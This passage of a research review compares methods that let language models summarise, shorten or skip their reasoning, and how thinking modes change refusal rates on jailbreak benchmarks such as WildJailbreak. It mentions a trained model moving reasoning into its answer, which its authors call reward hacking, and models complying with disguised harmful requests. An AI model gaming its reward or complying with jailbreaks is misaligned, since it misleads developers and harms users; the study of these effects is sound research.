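The 21% improvement on AIME 2024 reported in the abstract is a gain of 21.46 percentage points over the self-summarising model's own score before reinforcement learning. The fairer baseline is the model trained on ordinary traces, which the self-summarising model beats by 12.19 points. With the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, that advantage shrinks to about 2 points, but the average wait still halves, from 535 seconds to 265.

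Yan and colleagues also replaced the model's summaries with ones by the small Qwen chat model that had written the training summaries. This raised scores on three mathematics competitions by 0.8 to 2.9 points before reinforcement learning, but lowered them by 1.2 to 2.5 points afterwards. A second model can therefore improve the results of a model that has not learned to summarise well, which is a further reason to suspect that GPT-4o contributed to Zhao and colleagues' gains. The gains here are far smaller than the 26 points that s1.1-32B gained on MMLU-Pro, though the set-ups are quite different.

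In *Accordion-Thinking* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a step of detailed reasoning, summarises it, and then loses access to the detail. It keeps every earlier summary instead of only the latest one. The researchers could also leave the detail in place, which let them measure what the model loses by relying on summaries, using average scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and training | Detail kept (%) | Detail discarded (%) |
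|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuning only | 48.5 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plus reinforcement learning | 52.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuning only | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, plus reinforcement learning | 52.0 | 52.1 |

The reinforcement-learning rows compare separate models, each trained in the mode shown. When Yang and colleagues discarded the detail at test time from models trained with it in place, accuracy dropped by 1.9 and 2.8 points. Apparently a model must be trained to work from its summaries before it includes the information it will need in them. This training seems worthwhile, because discarding the detail roughly halved the longest text the 4B model had to hold in memory. On a 48 GB graphics card, the model's throughput rose from 1,483 tokens per second to between 5,612 and 5,888.

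*ReSum* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to summarise. With its best setting, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 28.81% on six mathematics test sets, compared with 25.47% after ordinary reinforcement learning. With the smallest sampling budget, the model scored half a percentage point below that baseline.

On hard problems, these results are much better than those for zero-thinking, and they include competition mathematics, which Zhao and colleagues did not test with summaries. But the benchmarks behind these results cover mathematics, science and programming, and none measures safety. This matters because the training rewards correct answers and sometimes speed, so it does not encourage the model to carry a concern about harm from one round to the next. If a summary omits the concern, the model would have to notice the problem again from the question alone.

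### The summaries that users see

Companies also show users summaries of a model's thinking, but these don't affect the answer. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude answers from its full reasoning, and a different model writes the summary, which the thinking model never receives. Developers pay for all the thinking tokens, so the billed token count does not match the length of the text they see. On newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it, and no setting reveals the raw trace.

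In later turns of a conversation, the developer sends back an encrypted copy of Claude's full reasoning. If the summary was hidden and the developer writes text in the empty summary field, Anthropic's system ignores that text. Outside researchers therefore cannot use the field to replace Claude's thinking with a summary, which Zhao and colleagues were able to do with open models.

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes a format that can return the open model's raw trace together with a summary. OpenAI says developers may show users the summary but should not show them the raw trace, though it considers the trace potentially useful for research into how models work.

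## Choosing a mode for each query

Mode selection decides for each query whether, or how much, the model thinks, whereas skipping, shortening and summarising each apply one mode to every query in a benchmark. For example, the model could answer a simple question immediately but produce a full reasoning trace for a competition problem. The decision comes before any thinking, so it must be based on the prompt alone.

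### Deciding before any thinking

Tan and colleagues treat mode selection as a harder version of stopping early. A stopping rule repeatedly applies a test, Exit(Q, T), to the question Q and the thinking T written so far. A selector applies the test once, to Exit(Q, T₀), where T₀ is an empty trace or a stock sentence. Because T₀ is the same for every question, the selector must rely on the question's wording alone, without the evidence a stopping rule can use, such as the model reaching the same answer twice.

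To find out how much this matters, Tan and colleagues ran six stopping rules at step zero. They also tried Pre-Judge, which asks the model whether the question needs reasoning. The table shows some of the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in percent.

| Method | MATH-500, skipped | MATH-500, accuracy | GPQA Diamond, skipped | GPQA Diamond, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 0 | 93.0 | 0 | 47.5 |
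| Ask for a confidence score | 76.8 | 82.6 | 54.5 | 29.3 |
| Pre-Judge | 26.6 | 90.0 | 20.7 | 38.9 |
| DEER | 8.4 | 93.2 | 4.0 | 47.0 |
| Entropy of a trial answer | 8.4 | 92.6 | 26.8 | 48.0 |
| Never think | 100 | 78.0 | 100 | 19.2 |

When asked for a confidence score, the model was very overconfident and skipped thinking on more than half of the graduate-level science questions. DEER, which uses the model's token probabilities, preserved accuracy mainly by almost never skipping, and saved only 4.6% of the tokens on MATH-500. The entropy method did better on GPQA Diamond, using 21% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. But these methods were unstable across models. With the 32B model, DEER skipped thinking on 73.7% of GPQA Diamond but only 20.8% of MATH-500, which is easier. Tan and colleagues conclude that such signals are not enough to solve the problem.

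### A bonus for not thinking

*AdaptThink* trains the choice into the model by reinforcement learning. The first token settles the mode, because a response that begins with the end marker has an empty trace. Let s(y) be 1 if response y skips thinking and 0 otherwise, and let R(x, y) be 1 if y answers prompt x correctly and 0 otherwise. The aim is to skip as often as possible without becoming less accurate than the original model:

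maximise E[s(y)] subject to E[R(x, y)] ≥ E[R(x, y′)]

Here y comes from the model in training and y′ from a frozen copy of the original. A standard technique moves the constraint into the objective with a weight λ:

maximise E[s(y) + λ · (R(x, y) − R(x, y′))]

Dividing by λ and writing δ = 1/λ gives a score, called the advantage, for each response:

A(x, y) = δ · s(y) + R(x, y) − R_ref(x)

R_ref(x) is the original model's accuracy on prompt x, estimated from 16 responses before training starts. The bonus for not thinking, δ, is 0.05 in the main experiments. Training makes responses with a high advantage more likely.

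If R_skip and R_think are the model's accuracies on a prompt in the two modes, skipping has an average advantage of δ + R_skip − R_ref, and thinking has R_think − R_ref. Skipping becomes more likely only if its advantage is positive and larger than that of thinking. Suppose δ is 0.05, the original model answers a prompt correctly 90% of the time, and the model in training does so 87% of the time without thinking and 90% with it. The advantage of skipping is 0.05 + 0.87 − 0.90 = 0.02 and that of thinking is 0, so skipping has the larger advantage. On a harder prompt, where the model is right only 60% of the time without thinking, the advantage of skipping is −0.25 and the model learns to think.

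As the example shows, a fixed bonus does not strictly enforce the original constraint. It allows skipping to lower accuracy by almost 5 points on any prompt. With a bonus of 0.1, the 1.5B model skipped thinking in 83.5% of its attempts at AIME 2024 problems and scored 26.7%, below the original model's 29.4%.

The original model almost never starts a response with the end marker, so it would have no skipped responses to learn from. Training therefore fixes the first token. In half of the samples it is the end marker, in the other half it is a common opening word such as "Alright", and the model writes the rest. The loss function corrects for this altered sampling by comparing each response's probability under the current model with its probability under the sampling scheme. Keeping this even split throughout training also prevents either mode from disappearing before the model has learned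 where it is useful.

### What AdaptThink achieved

The training data were 40,000 mathematics problems. Each cell below gives the original model's result, then the trained model's.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Skipped after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 79.0 → 83.1 | 978 → 480 | 86.9 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 80.6 → 82.0 | 4,887 → 1,782 | 76.8 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.4 → 31.0 | 12,073 → 6,679 | 40.4 |
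| 7B, GSM8K | 87.9 → 91.0 | 682 → 309 | 99.6 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 90.2 → 92.0 | 3,674 → 1,875 | 76.6 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.5 → 55.6 | 10,306 → 8,599 | 6.3 |

On average across the three benchmarks, the 1.5B model's responses became 53% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points. On MATH-500, which sorts problems into five levels of difficulty, the trained models skipped thinking on most Level 1 problems and thought more often as the level rose. At most levels they were more accurate than the original models were in either mode.

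The gain in accuracy probably comes from the reinforcement learning rather than from the skipping. When *AdaptThink* set the bonus for skipping to zero, the 1.5B model gained 5.5 points instead of 2.4, and its responses still became 33% shorter. The bonus therefore shortened responses further but reduced the accuracy gain by about 3 points. Without the bonus, the model still skipped thinking on 70.4% of GSM8K problems and 50.0% of MATH-500 problems, but on only 0.2% of AIME 2024 problems. This is better evidence that easy problems do not need a trace, because the reward did not favour skipping.

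Showing a model which mode worked better on each problem did not teach it to choose well. In one comparison, researchers fine-tuned the 1.5B model on correct responses, each taken from the mode with the higher success rate on that problem. The model then skipped thinking on 8.8% of the elementary problems in GSM8K but on 21.0% of the harder competition problems in AIME 2024, and its average score fell by 5.1 points.

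AdaptThink also worked on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that it was not trained on. The 7B model skipped thinking on 16% of the questions, used 32% fewer tokens and kept its accuracy (63.4% before, 63.6% after). Skipping thinking on a sixth of the questions could hardly cut token use by a third on its own, so the remaining traces must have become shorter too.

### Other ways to train the choice

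Tu, Lin and colleagues found in *Learning When to Think* (NeurIPS 2025) that when an ellipsis follows the start marker of the thinking trace, R1's distilled models sometimes close the trace at once and sometimes think at length, regardless of difficulty. Their method, AutoThink, uses this to obtain examples of both modes and then trains the model to choose between them. A correct answer earns 2 points without thinking and 1 point with it, while a wrong answer loses 1 point without thinking and scores 0 with it.

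This reward can favour skipping at a much larger loss of accuracy than AdaptThink's can. If the model is right with probability p when it thinks and q when it skips, the expected rewards are p and 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1. Skipping therefore has the higher expected reward when q > (1 + p)/3. For p = 0.90 the threshold is about 0.63, so skipping can lower accuracy on an easy prompt by up to 26 points and still be favoured. For p = 0.30 the threshold is about 0.43, so skipping is favoured only if it is more accurate than thinking.

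With this reward alone, the model soon thought on every problem. When Tu and colleagues added a reward for brevity, it stopped thinking on any of them. *Ada-RS* (2026) describes the same risk, that the model settles on a single mode, for trained selectors in general. AutoThink's first training stage avoids this by lowering the reward for whichever mode makes up more than half of a batch. The second stage removes this adjustment so the model can improve in both modes, and the third favours shorter correct answers.

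AutoThink evidently moves some of a model's reasoning from the thinking trace into the answer. When Tu and colleagues forced the trained 1.5B model to close its trace immediately on every problem, it still used 4,722 tokens on average, compared with 5,108 when it could choose whether to think. Its accuracy fell only from 51.7% to 50.9%. Before training, a no-thinking prompt had cut the same model's average to 2,528 tokens and its accuracy to 37.5%. Tu and colleagues list reasoning in the answer as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers intended.

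In *ARM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) widen the choice to four formats: a direct answer, a short chain of reasoning, program code and a long trace. They first fine-tuned a model on 10,800 questions, each solved in all four formats. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made the model use the long trace for almost every question within about ten steps, because that format was the most accurate. ARM prevents this by multiplying the reward for a correct response by G/F, where G is the number of responses sampled for the question and F is the number in the same format. If one response out of eight is a direct answer and seven are long traces, the reward is multiplied by 8 for a correct direct answer and by 8/7 for a correct long trace. The multiplier shrinks to 1 by the end of training, so the model keeps using the shorter formats only where they are accurate.

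ARM's headline comparison understates how much accuracy it gives up to save tokens. In single attempts over seven benchmarks, ARM-7B scored about 1 point lower than a separate model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But when users make ARM-7B write a long trace every time, it averages 74.5% with 1,047 tokens, against 72.0% with 766 tokens when it chooses the format itself. Wu and colleagues also offer a more careful mode, in which the model answers in all three shorter formats and writes a long trace only if the answers disagree. This mode reaches 75.2% but needs 1,856 tokens, far more than thinking every time, so gauging a question's difficulty better can use more tokens than it saves.

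ASRR, the method in *When to Continue Thinking*, closes the trace with a stock sentence on every query, and the model can then either answer directly or continue reasoning in its answer. Training penalises length only when accuracy within a group of training samples reaches a threshold, which the main experiments set at 100%. Below that threshold, only correctness is rewarded, so the model is not pushed to be brief on problems it still gets wrong. After training, the 7B model continued reasoning on 81.5% of AIME 2024 problems and 0.3% of GSM8K problems.

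The table sets the four methods side by side. The last column gives results for the 7B models on each paper's hardest mathematics benchmark.

| Method | What the model chooses | What the reward favours | Hardest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink | A full or an empty trace | Correct answers, plus a small bonus for skipping | AIME 2024: 53.5% → 55.6%, 17% fewer tokens |
| AutoThink | A full or an empty trace | Correct answers, with double reward for skipping and a penalty for skipping wrongly | AIME 2024: 52.7% → 54.8%, 41% fewer tokens |
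| ARM | One of four formats | Correct answers, with extra reward for rare formats early in training | AIME 2025: 20.0% → 20.0%, 8% more tokens |
| ASRR | Whether to reason after a closed trace | Correct answers, and short ones once accuracy is high | AIME 2024: 56.0% → 58.1%, 8% fewer tokens |

In this column, the baseline for AdaptThink and AutoThink is the original distilled model. ARM and ASRR use a stricter baseline, a model that has already had ordinary reinforcement learning. ARM's figures also use a majority vote over eight responses. None of the methods lost accuracy here, but the stricter comparisons show almost no savings. A good selector should save little on the hardest problems, since nearly all of them need thinking. AutoThink's 41% saving also shrinks on DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model with extensive earlier training, where it saved 3% of the tokens on AIME 2024 and accuracy slipped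 from 42.3% to 41.9%. The benefit of mode selection comes mainly from easy queries, so its value to a developer depends on how many easy queries users send.

### Outside mathematics

Tu and colleagues tested their 1.5B model, which was trained on mathematics, on science, general knowledge and programming questions. Average accuracy barely changed (36.6% to 36.5%), while the average response fell from 8,708 tokens to 5,337. Later work has extended the choice of mode to other kinds of task. *ARM2* (2025) adds images and executable code to ARM's formats. *Beacon* (2026) trains a model to decide whether to write code for visual problems. A correct solution that uses code gets full reward only if every attempt without code failed.

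*When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test outside mathematics. Agents work through a task in many turns, and most think before every action. From the second turn on, an agent can reread its earlier thinking, so a selector has more information than it would with a single question. The paper's method, RACE, identifies unnecessary thinking by removing the thinking from one turn of a successful run and measuring how much less probable the recorded actions become in that turn and all later ones. If no action's probability falls by more than a set amount, RACE treats the thinking as unnecessary and trains the model to act directly in such situations.

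Cheng and colleagues also trained an AdaptThink version of the same model, Qwen3.5-9B. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, with the average number of thinking tokens per task in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary training | AdaptThink | RACE | Turns RACE skipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 74.55 (2,073) | 64.49 (1,252) | 73.28 (1,403) | 69.65 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 52.00 (2,702) | 44.60 (748) | 53.40 (535) | 55.72 |
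| AppWorld (using apps) | 65.30 (3,545) | 68.72 (2,381) | 65.13 (1,900) | 52.15 |
| DeepSearch (answering by searching) | 35.75 (2,163) | 33.50 (1,481) | 35.00 (822) | 5.77 |

RACE stayed within 1.4 points of ordinary training on every task and used 32% to 80% fewer thinking tokens. On DeepSearch, it almost never skipped thinking and saved tokens by thinking more briefly. AdaptThink had the best result on AppWorld but lost 7 to 10 points on ScienceWorld and WebShop. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) similarly lets an agent choose at each turn between a written trace and a short block of internal computation that produces no text.

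In all these experiments, success means a correct answer or a completed task. A selector for general use would also receive harmful requests, where the right outcome may be a refusal.

### The best mode for each benchmark

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, different modes suited different tasks, most clearly for QwQ-32B. The table lists the modes for which they give exact scores. One of these, Summary-Thinking-Plus, adds the trace's first sentence to the summary.

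| Benchmark | Best mode | Score | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Summary-Thinking-Plus | 76.18 | Summary, 76.07 |
| LiveBench | Full deliberation | 68.64 | Summary-Thinking-Plus, 68.44 |
| IFEval | Summary-Thinking-Plus | 78.92 | Summary, 77.26 |
| MT-Bench | Summary-Thinking-Plus | 8.67 | Zero-thinking and summary, 8.57 |
| StrongReject | Zero-thinking | 98.33 | Full deliberation and Summary-Thinking-Plus, 95.00 |
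| WildJailbreak | Zero-thinking | 59.65 | Summary-Thinking-Plus, 12.35 |

No single mode scores best on every test, but two would be almost enough: Summary-Thinking-Plus for the four helpfulness tests and zero-thinking for the two safety tests. Full deliberation beats Summary-Thinking-Plus on LiveBench, but by only 0.20 points. Using zero-thinking instead of Summary-Thinking-Plus lowers the MMLU-Pro score by 28 points, and the reverse mistake lowers the WildJailbreak score by 47. A selector would have to identify harmful prompts to choose correctly every time.

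An imperfect selector would lose some of the gain in both safety and accuracy. Suppose it sends 80% of jailbreak prompts and 10% of ordinary questions to zero-thinking, and that its mistakes are unrelated to how the model would have answered. The refusal rate on WildJailbreak would be 0.8 × 59.65 + 0.2 × 12.35 = 50.2%, and the score on MMLU-Pro would be 0.9 × 76.18 + 0.1 × 48.24 = 73.4%. That would still be a large improvement in safety for a small loss in knowledge if harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks did not suffer, but Zhao and colleagues did not test any such prompts.

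If a selector could identify jailbreak prompts with certainty, switching modes would be almost pointless, because the system could refuse them all without running the model. That would be safer than switching to zero-thinking, where QwQ-32B still complied at least partly with 40% of the jailbreak prompts. Switching is more useful when a prompt looks like a jailbreak but the selector's confidence is too low to justify refusing outright. Wrong refusals are also most likely in these cases.

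### Difficulty is a poor guide to harm

AdaptThink, AutoThink, ARM and ASRR all learn to recognise difficulty, because their rewards depend on whether an answer is right. Difficulty is a poor guide to harm, since writing a threatening letter to a neighbour is easy for a language model and proving a theorem is hard but harmless. The question of how much of a common painkiller is dangerous has a short factual answer, but the best response depends on whether the person seems to be a worried parent or someone in crisis. A selector based on difficulty would probably skip thinking on that question, although it may be one of the few short questions that deserve some thought.

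Jailbreak prompts could cause the opposite error. They are often long and elaborate, so such a selector may classify them as difficult and choose full thinking. For QwQ-32B, that would be the wrong mode, because skipping helps most on these prompts. This remains a guess, since none of the four papers measured how often its selector chooses thinking for disguised requests.

The safer mode depends on the model and the kind of request, so even reliable harm detection is not enough to choose between modes. *SafeRBench* (2025) switched thinking on and off in the Qwen3 models and found that thinking made the smallest (0.6B parameters) and largest (235B) riskier but mid-sized ones safer. According to *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), thinking tends to make models less safe on plain harmful prompts but protects many of them against certain attacks. Under one such attack, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b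 had a harmful-compliance rate of 0% in its slow-thinking mode and 35.2% in its fast one, so a rule that skipped thinking on every suspicious prompt would have made that model more dangerous.

### Training on harmful and harmless requests together

None of the four selectors was trained on harmful requests, and only ASRR comes with safety results. *When to Continue Thinking* compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning on two sets of harmful questions. With ASRR, the 1.5B model's share of harmless responses rose from 70.1% to 83.2% on BeaverTails and from 61.7% to 83.4% on HarmfulQA. The 7B model's share rose from 86.8% to 91.8% and from 90.4% to 96.8%. The paper attributes these gains to selective reasoning, but ASRR closes the trace on every query, and closing the trace alone makes these distilled models safer. The comparison includes no version that always skips thinking, so it is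 not evidence that choosing helped. It also includes no over-refusal rate.

Some safety research uses both general and harmful prompts. *EASE* (2025) trains small models to reason about safety only when a query seems to need it. The models did so on 78.2% to 81.3% of WildJailbreak prompts and never on general tasks, but these covered school mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, which are easy to tell apart from jailbreak prompts. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) trains on 10,000 each of general, harmful and jailbreak queries, but its safety check comes after the model has finished thinking, so it does not choose a mode based on the prompt.

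*SafeDepth* (2026) also measures both errors, but in models that vary the computation per token rather than the length of the trace. On WildJailbreak, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 8.33% of the prompts, compared with 41.67% and 31.25% for two adaptive versions, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip. Both versions also refused more harmless requests. Another adaptive model became more harmful but refused fewer harmless requests, so the effect on these refusals is hard to predict.

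A selector's training data could determine what it learns. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) warns that a model may find it easier to refuse everything suspicious than to work out a suitable response to each prompt. A selector could take a similar shortcut by skipping the thinking whenever a prompt looks suspicious. With an empty trace, R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused 89% of disguised harmful prompts, compared with 28% after full deliberation. Suppose the same model answers 20% of disguised harmless prompts with an empty trace and 95% after thinking. These last two figures are invented, because nobody has measured them.

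| Share of correct decisions (%) | Always skip | Always think | Choose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only | 89 | 28 | 89 |
| Harmless prompts only | 20 | 95 | 95 |
| Equal mixture | 54.5 | 61.5 | 92 |

A selector trained only on the harmful prompts would learn to skip thinking on any prompt that looks disguised. On the mixture, always thinking scores 7 points higher than skipping, which outweighs AdaptThink's bonus of 0.05 for skipping. To get close to 92%, the selector would have to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with the same disguise before the model has thought about either.

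## Models sold with a thinking switch or with adaptive thinking

Several companies now sell models that can answer with or without thinking. Some give the user a switch, as Alibaba does with Qwen3, and others let the model choose, as Anthropic does with recent versions of Claude. These developers trained their models to answer without a thinking trace, whereas researchers had to force an empty trace on the distilled models of early 2025 to make them skip thinking. The newer models sometimes still reason when thinking is switched off.

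### One set of weights for two kinds of answer

A hybrid model learns both modes from examples. One control token in the prompt asks for thinking, and the training response that follows it contains a full trace. Another control token asks for no thinking, and the response that follows has an empty trace and then the answer. If x is the question, c the control token and y the response, fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise

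L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(y | x, c)

summed over examples of both kinds. The same weights have to produce both kinds of response. When a user switches thinking off, the control token makes a short, direct answer more probable, but nothing stops the model from working through the problem in the answer instead.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 and found that it often still reasons in its answer when thinking is switched off. The paper also names Google's Gemini, OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V3.1 as models that let users control thinking, but its tests were on Qwen3. On one geometry problem with thinking off, Qwen3-8B left its thinking trace empty, wrote "Wait — this is not correct" in the middle of its answer, and gave the wrong final answer, 51. With thinking on, it gave the right answer, 113.

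The table compares Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model that has no thinking mode. Each cell lists the results for the chat model, Qwen3-8B with thinking off and Qwen3-8B with thinking on, in that order. Reflection words, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", are counted over all the responses.

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|
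| MATH-500 | 59.94 / 82.90 / 92.82 | 703 / 958 / 4,384 | 0 / 646 / 83,703 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.67 / 24.00 / 63.33 | 1,729 / 4,062 / 11,395 | 0 / 184 / 12,184 |
| GPQA | 30.15 / 47.93 / 59.14 | 775 / 1,365 / 7,451 | 0 / 616 / 66,152 |

Turning thinking off cut token use by 64 to 82%, but Qwen3-8B still produced more tokens than the chat model, and more than twice as many on AIME 2024.

Self-questioning is rare with thinking off. The accuracy figures are consistent with ten responses to each MATH-500 problem, and if that is the count, each response contains on average about 0.13 reflection words with thinking off and 16.7 with it on. Some of the extra length may just be fuller working from a better model. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b classify responses from three Qwen3 models, and it labelled 92 to 100% of those written with thinking off as containing reasoning. However, it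 counted any chain of reasoning in the visible answer, so a chat model that shows its working on a mathematics problem might get the same label.

Comparing models trained from the same base is more informative. The researchers trained one 7B base model in three ways, using 80,000 examples each time. The examples were all full traces, all direct answers, or a mixture of the two. On MATH-500 with thinking off, the mixed model averaged 2,971 tokens and produced 64,622 reflection words, while the model trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens and produced none. Thinking clearly leaks into the mixed model's direct answers, and the leak must come from the traces in its training data.

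The leak also made the answers more accurate. The mixed model scored 77.42% with thinking off, against 53.10% for the model trained on direct answers. This helps users who want a correct solution, but not those who switched thinking off to save money. On the harder AIME 2024, the mixed model hardly leaked, with an average of 854 tokens and a single reflection word. It is unclear why the two mathematics tests differ so much.

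### Making the switch work better

Wang and colleagues identify four features of the training data that affect the leak, including its size. More data helped, and with 140,000 examples, answers to MATH-500 with thinking off averaged 776 tokens, close to the baseline's 609. Using different questions for the two modes, rather than giving each question both kinds of response, also helped, as did moderately increasing the number of direct answers.

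Training a model on traces alone before adding direct answers made its answers without thinking much shorter. Qwen3's developers trained their model in this order. When the researchers did the same with 20,000 examples, answers without thinking averaged 870 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 2,214 when the model saw both kinds of example from the start. On AIME 2024, they averaged 1,847 tokens, compared with 5,654. The researchers suggest that traces dominate the training signal, so a model that is still learning to reason has little chance to learn brevity, but they acknowledge that they have not tested this explanation.

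The combined recipe reduced the leak but did not remove it completely. It cut answers on MATH-500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 and the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522, while maintaining accuracy in both modes.

Much the same team later argued in *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that better data cannot fully solve the problem as long as both modes share all their weights. They gave each layer of the model two copies of its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, with one copy for each mode. The last control token in the prompt determines which copy the model uses in every layer for the whole response.

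During training, each example updates the shared weights and only the copy for its own mode, so training on traces can no longer overwrite what the other copy has learned about answering briefly. The model needs more memory but no more computation per token, because only one copy runs.

The next table shows results with thinking off. Each cell gives the result for the earlier two-stage recipe first, then for the version with separate copies. Both were trained on the same 54,000 examples.

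| Starting model and benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 35.33 → 44.67 | 8,665 → 4,101 | 6.01 → 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.28 → 82.36 | 1,040 → 702 | 0.15 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA Diamond | 45.96 → 45.86 | 2,514 → 736 | 5.34 → 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 3.33 → 26.00 | 1,037 → 1,329 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 63.56 → 83.20 | 593 → 614 | 0.31 → 0.01 |
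| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 30.00 → 30.00 | 2,910 → 3,857 | 3.22 → 0.00 |

Separate copies nearly eliminated reflection words, but their effect on length was less consistent. Answers became much shorter in the Qwen3 model and slightly or considerably longer in the Qwen2.5 model. Even the improved Qwen3 model used 4,101 tokens on an AIME problem with thinking off, much more than a direct answer would need. Its accuracy rose only on AIME 2024, while the Qwen2.5 model made large gains on both mathematics tests. With thinking on, the two Qwen3 versions scored within 1.4 points of each other on AIME 2024.

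Wang and colleagues conclude that controlling hybrid thinking is fundamentally an architectural problem. That seems too strong, since the 2025 recipe had already removed most reflection words on MATH-500 by changing only the data and the order of training. Token counts also depend heavily on the test set-up. With thinking off, the ordinary Qwen3-4B averages 5,022 tokens on AIME 2024 in the 2025 paper and 12,506 in the 2026 paper.

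### Qwen3's safety with thinking on and off

The leakage studies used mathematics, science and general knowledge questions and included no harmful requests. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts, with thinking on and off, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. Turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% in the 14B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32B model.

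With 2,000 prompts per run, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 3 points only one time in twenty. The 14B model's gap of 3.3 points is just above that threshold, and the other two gaps are clearly too large to be chance. Mao and colleagues point out that the largest model has the widest gap, but the 14B model has the narrowest, so the gap does not grow steadily with model size.

The choice of prompts affects compliance at least as much as the switch does. In the same paper's main experiments, Qwen3-32B complied with 12.25% of StrongReject requests and 48.18% of those in Sorry-Bench, another set of direct harmful requests. On a smaller sample of 250 WildJailbreak prompts, the same model complied with 35.2%, about 6 points below its rate with thinking on in the larger test. A study with only a few hundred prompts could easily miss the effect of the switch or get its direction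 wrong.

*SafeRBench* found that thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models less safe but made mid-sized ones safer. Its 1,128 harmful requests cover six subjects and three levels of severity in equal proportions. The benchmark measures how risky each answer's content is, how easily someone could act on it, and whether the model explicitly refused. Mid-sized models improved on all three measures with thinking on.

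The paper attributes the largest model's result to an "always-help" tendency, in which the model treats a harmful aim as if it had a legitimate purpose. In the benchmark's main results, the 235B model did not explicitly refuse in 79.57% of cases, compared with 46.19% for the 32B model. But the evidence at the largest size comes from a single model, which could differ from the others in more than size.

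The two studies appear to disagree about models between 8B and 32B. One possible reason is that the harmful requests in WildJailbreak are disguised, whereas *SafeRBench* took its requests from public collections and sorted them by subject and severity. The measures also differ. Llama Guard labels answers safe or unsafe, so an answer that discusses a harmful subject without usable detail could be labelled unsafe and still get a low risk rating in *SafeRBench*. Scoring the answers to both sets of requests with both kinds of judge would show which difference matters. Neither comparison includes harmless requests.

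### Why forced skipping had a larger effect

These gaps of 3 to 11 points are small compared with the effect of forcing distilled models to skip their thinking. The table compares Qwen3 with distilled models of the same size that Jiang and colleagues tested on WildJailbreak. It shows the percentage of responses that a version of Llama Guard judged unsafe.

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off or skipped | Difference |
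|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.2 | 3.2 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 35.4 | 6.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.2 | 2.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.6 | 32.3 | 3.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.8 | 1.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.5 | 30.9 | 10.6 |

The comparison is rough, because Jiang and colleagues used only 250 prompts and judged the trace together with the answer. The two families are fairly similar with thinking on. Almost all of the difference appears with thinking off, where the distilled models became very safe and Qwen3 did not. Qwen3's gaps are small mainly because it still gives many harmful answers without thinking, not because it is especially safe with thinking.

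Training probably explains this. Qwen3 has a proper no-thinking mode, in which it learned to give ordinary, helpful answers after an empty trace, so an empty trace is not a cue to refuse. Results from Rager and colleagues suggest that it is such a cue in R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Some of the safety that researchers gained by skipping thinking may therefore come from a quirk of DeepSeek's training data.

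Leakage might also narrow the gap, because a model that reasons in its answer has not really stopped thinking. But it is unlikely to be the main reason the gap is narrow, since models can also reason in their answers after a forced empty trace, and forcing one still had a very large effect on the distilled models. The size of the leakage effect is unknown because nobody has measured how much Qwen3 reasons in its answers to harmful requests.

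Results for forced skipping do not apply to a model with a built-in switch. Turning thinking off in Qwen3-32B would prevent about a quarter of its harmful answers to these prompts, but the model would still answer almost a third of the prompts harmfully.

### How Claude decides whether to think

Anthropic has sold hybrid models since Claude Sonnet 3.7. With the early ones, users chose between a quick default mode and an "extended thinking" mode. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, its report on how it tested the model, describes a new effort setting that affects how many tokens Claude uses for thinking, tool use and its answer. Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking in February 2026.

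With adaptive thinking, the model decides on each request whether to think and for how long, so one conversation can contain replies with and without a thinking trace. *Steering thinking*, part of Anthropic's current documentation, says Claude bases this decision on the request's complexity and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. A simple factual question may get an immediate reply, while a difficult bug or a multi-step mathematics problem leads to a trace.

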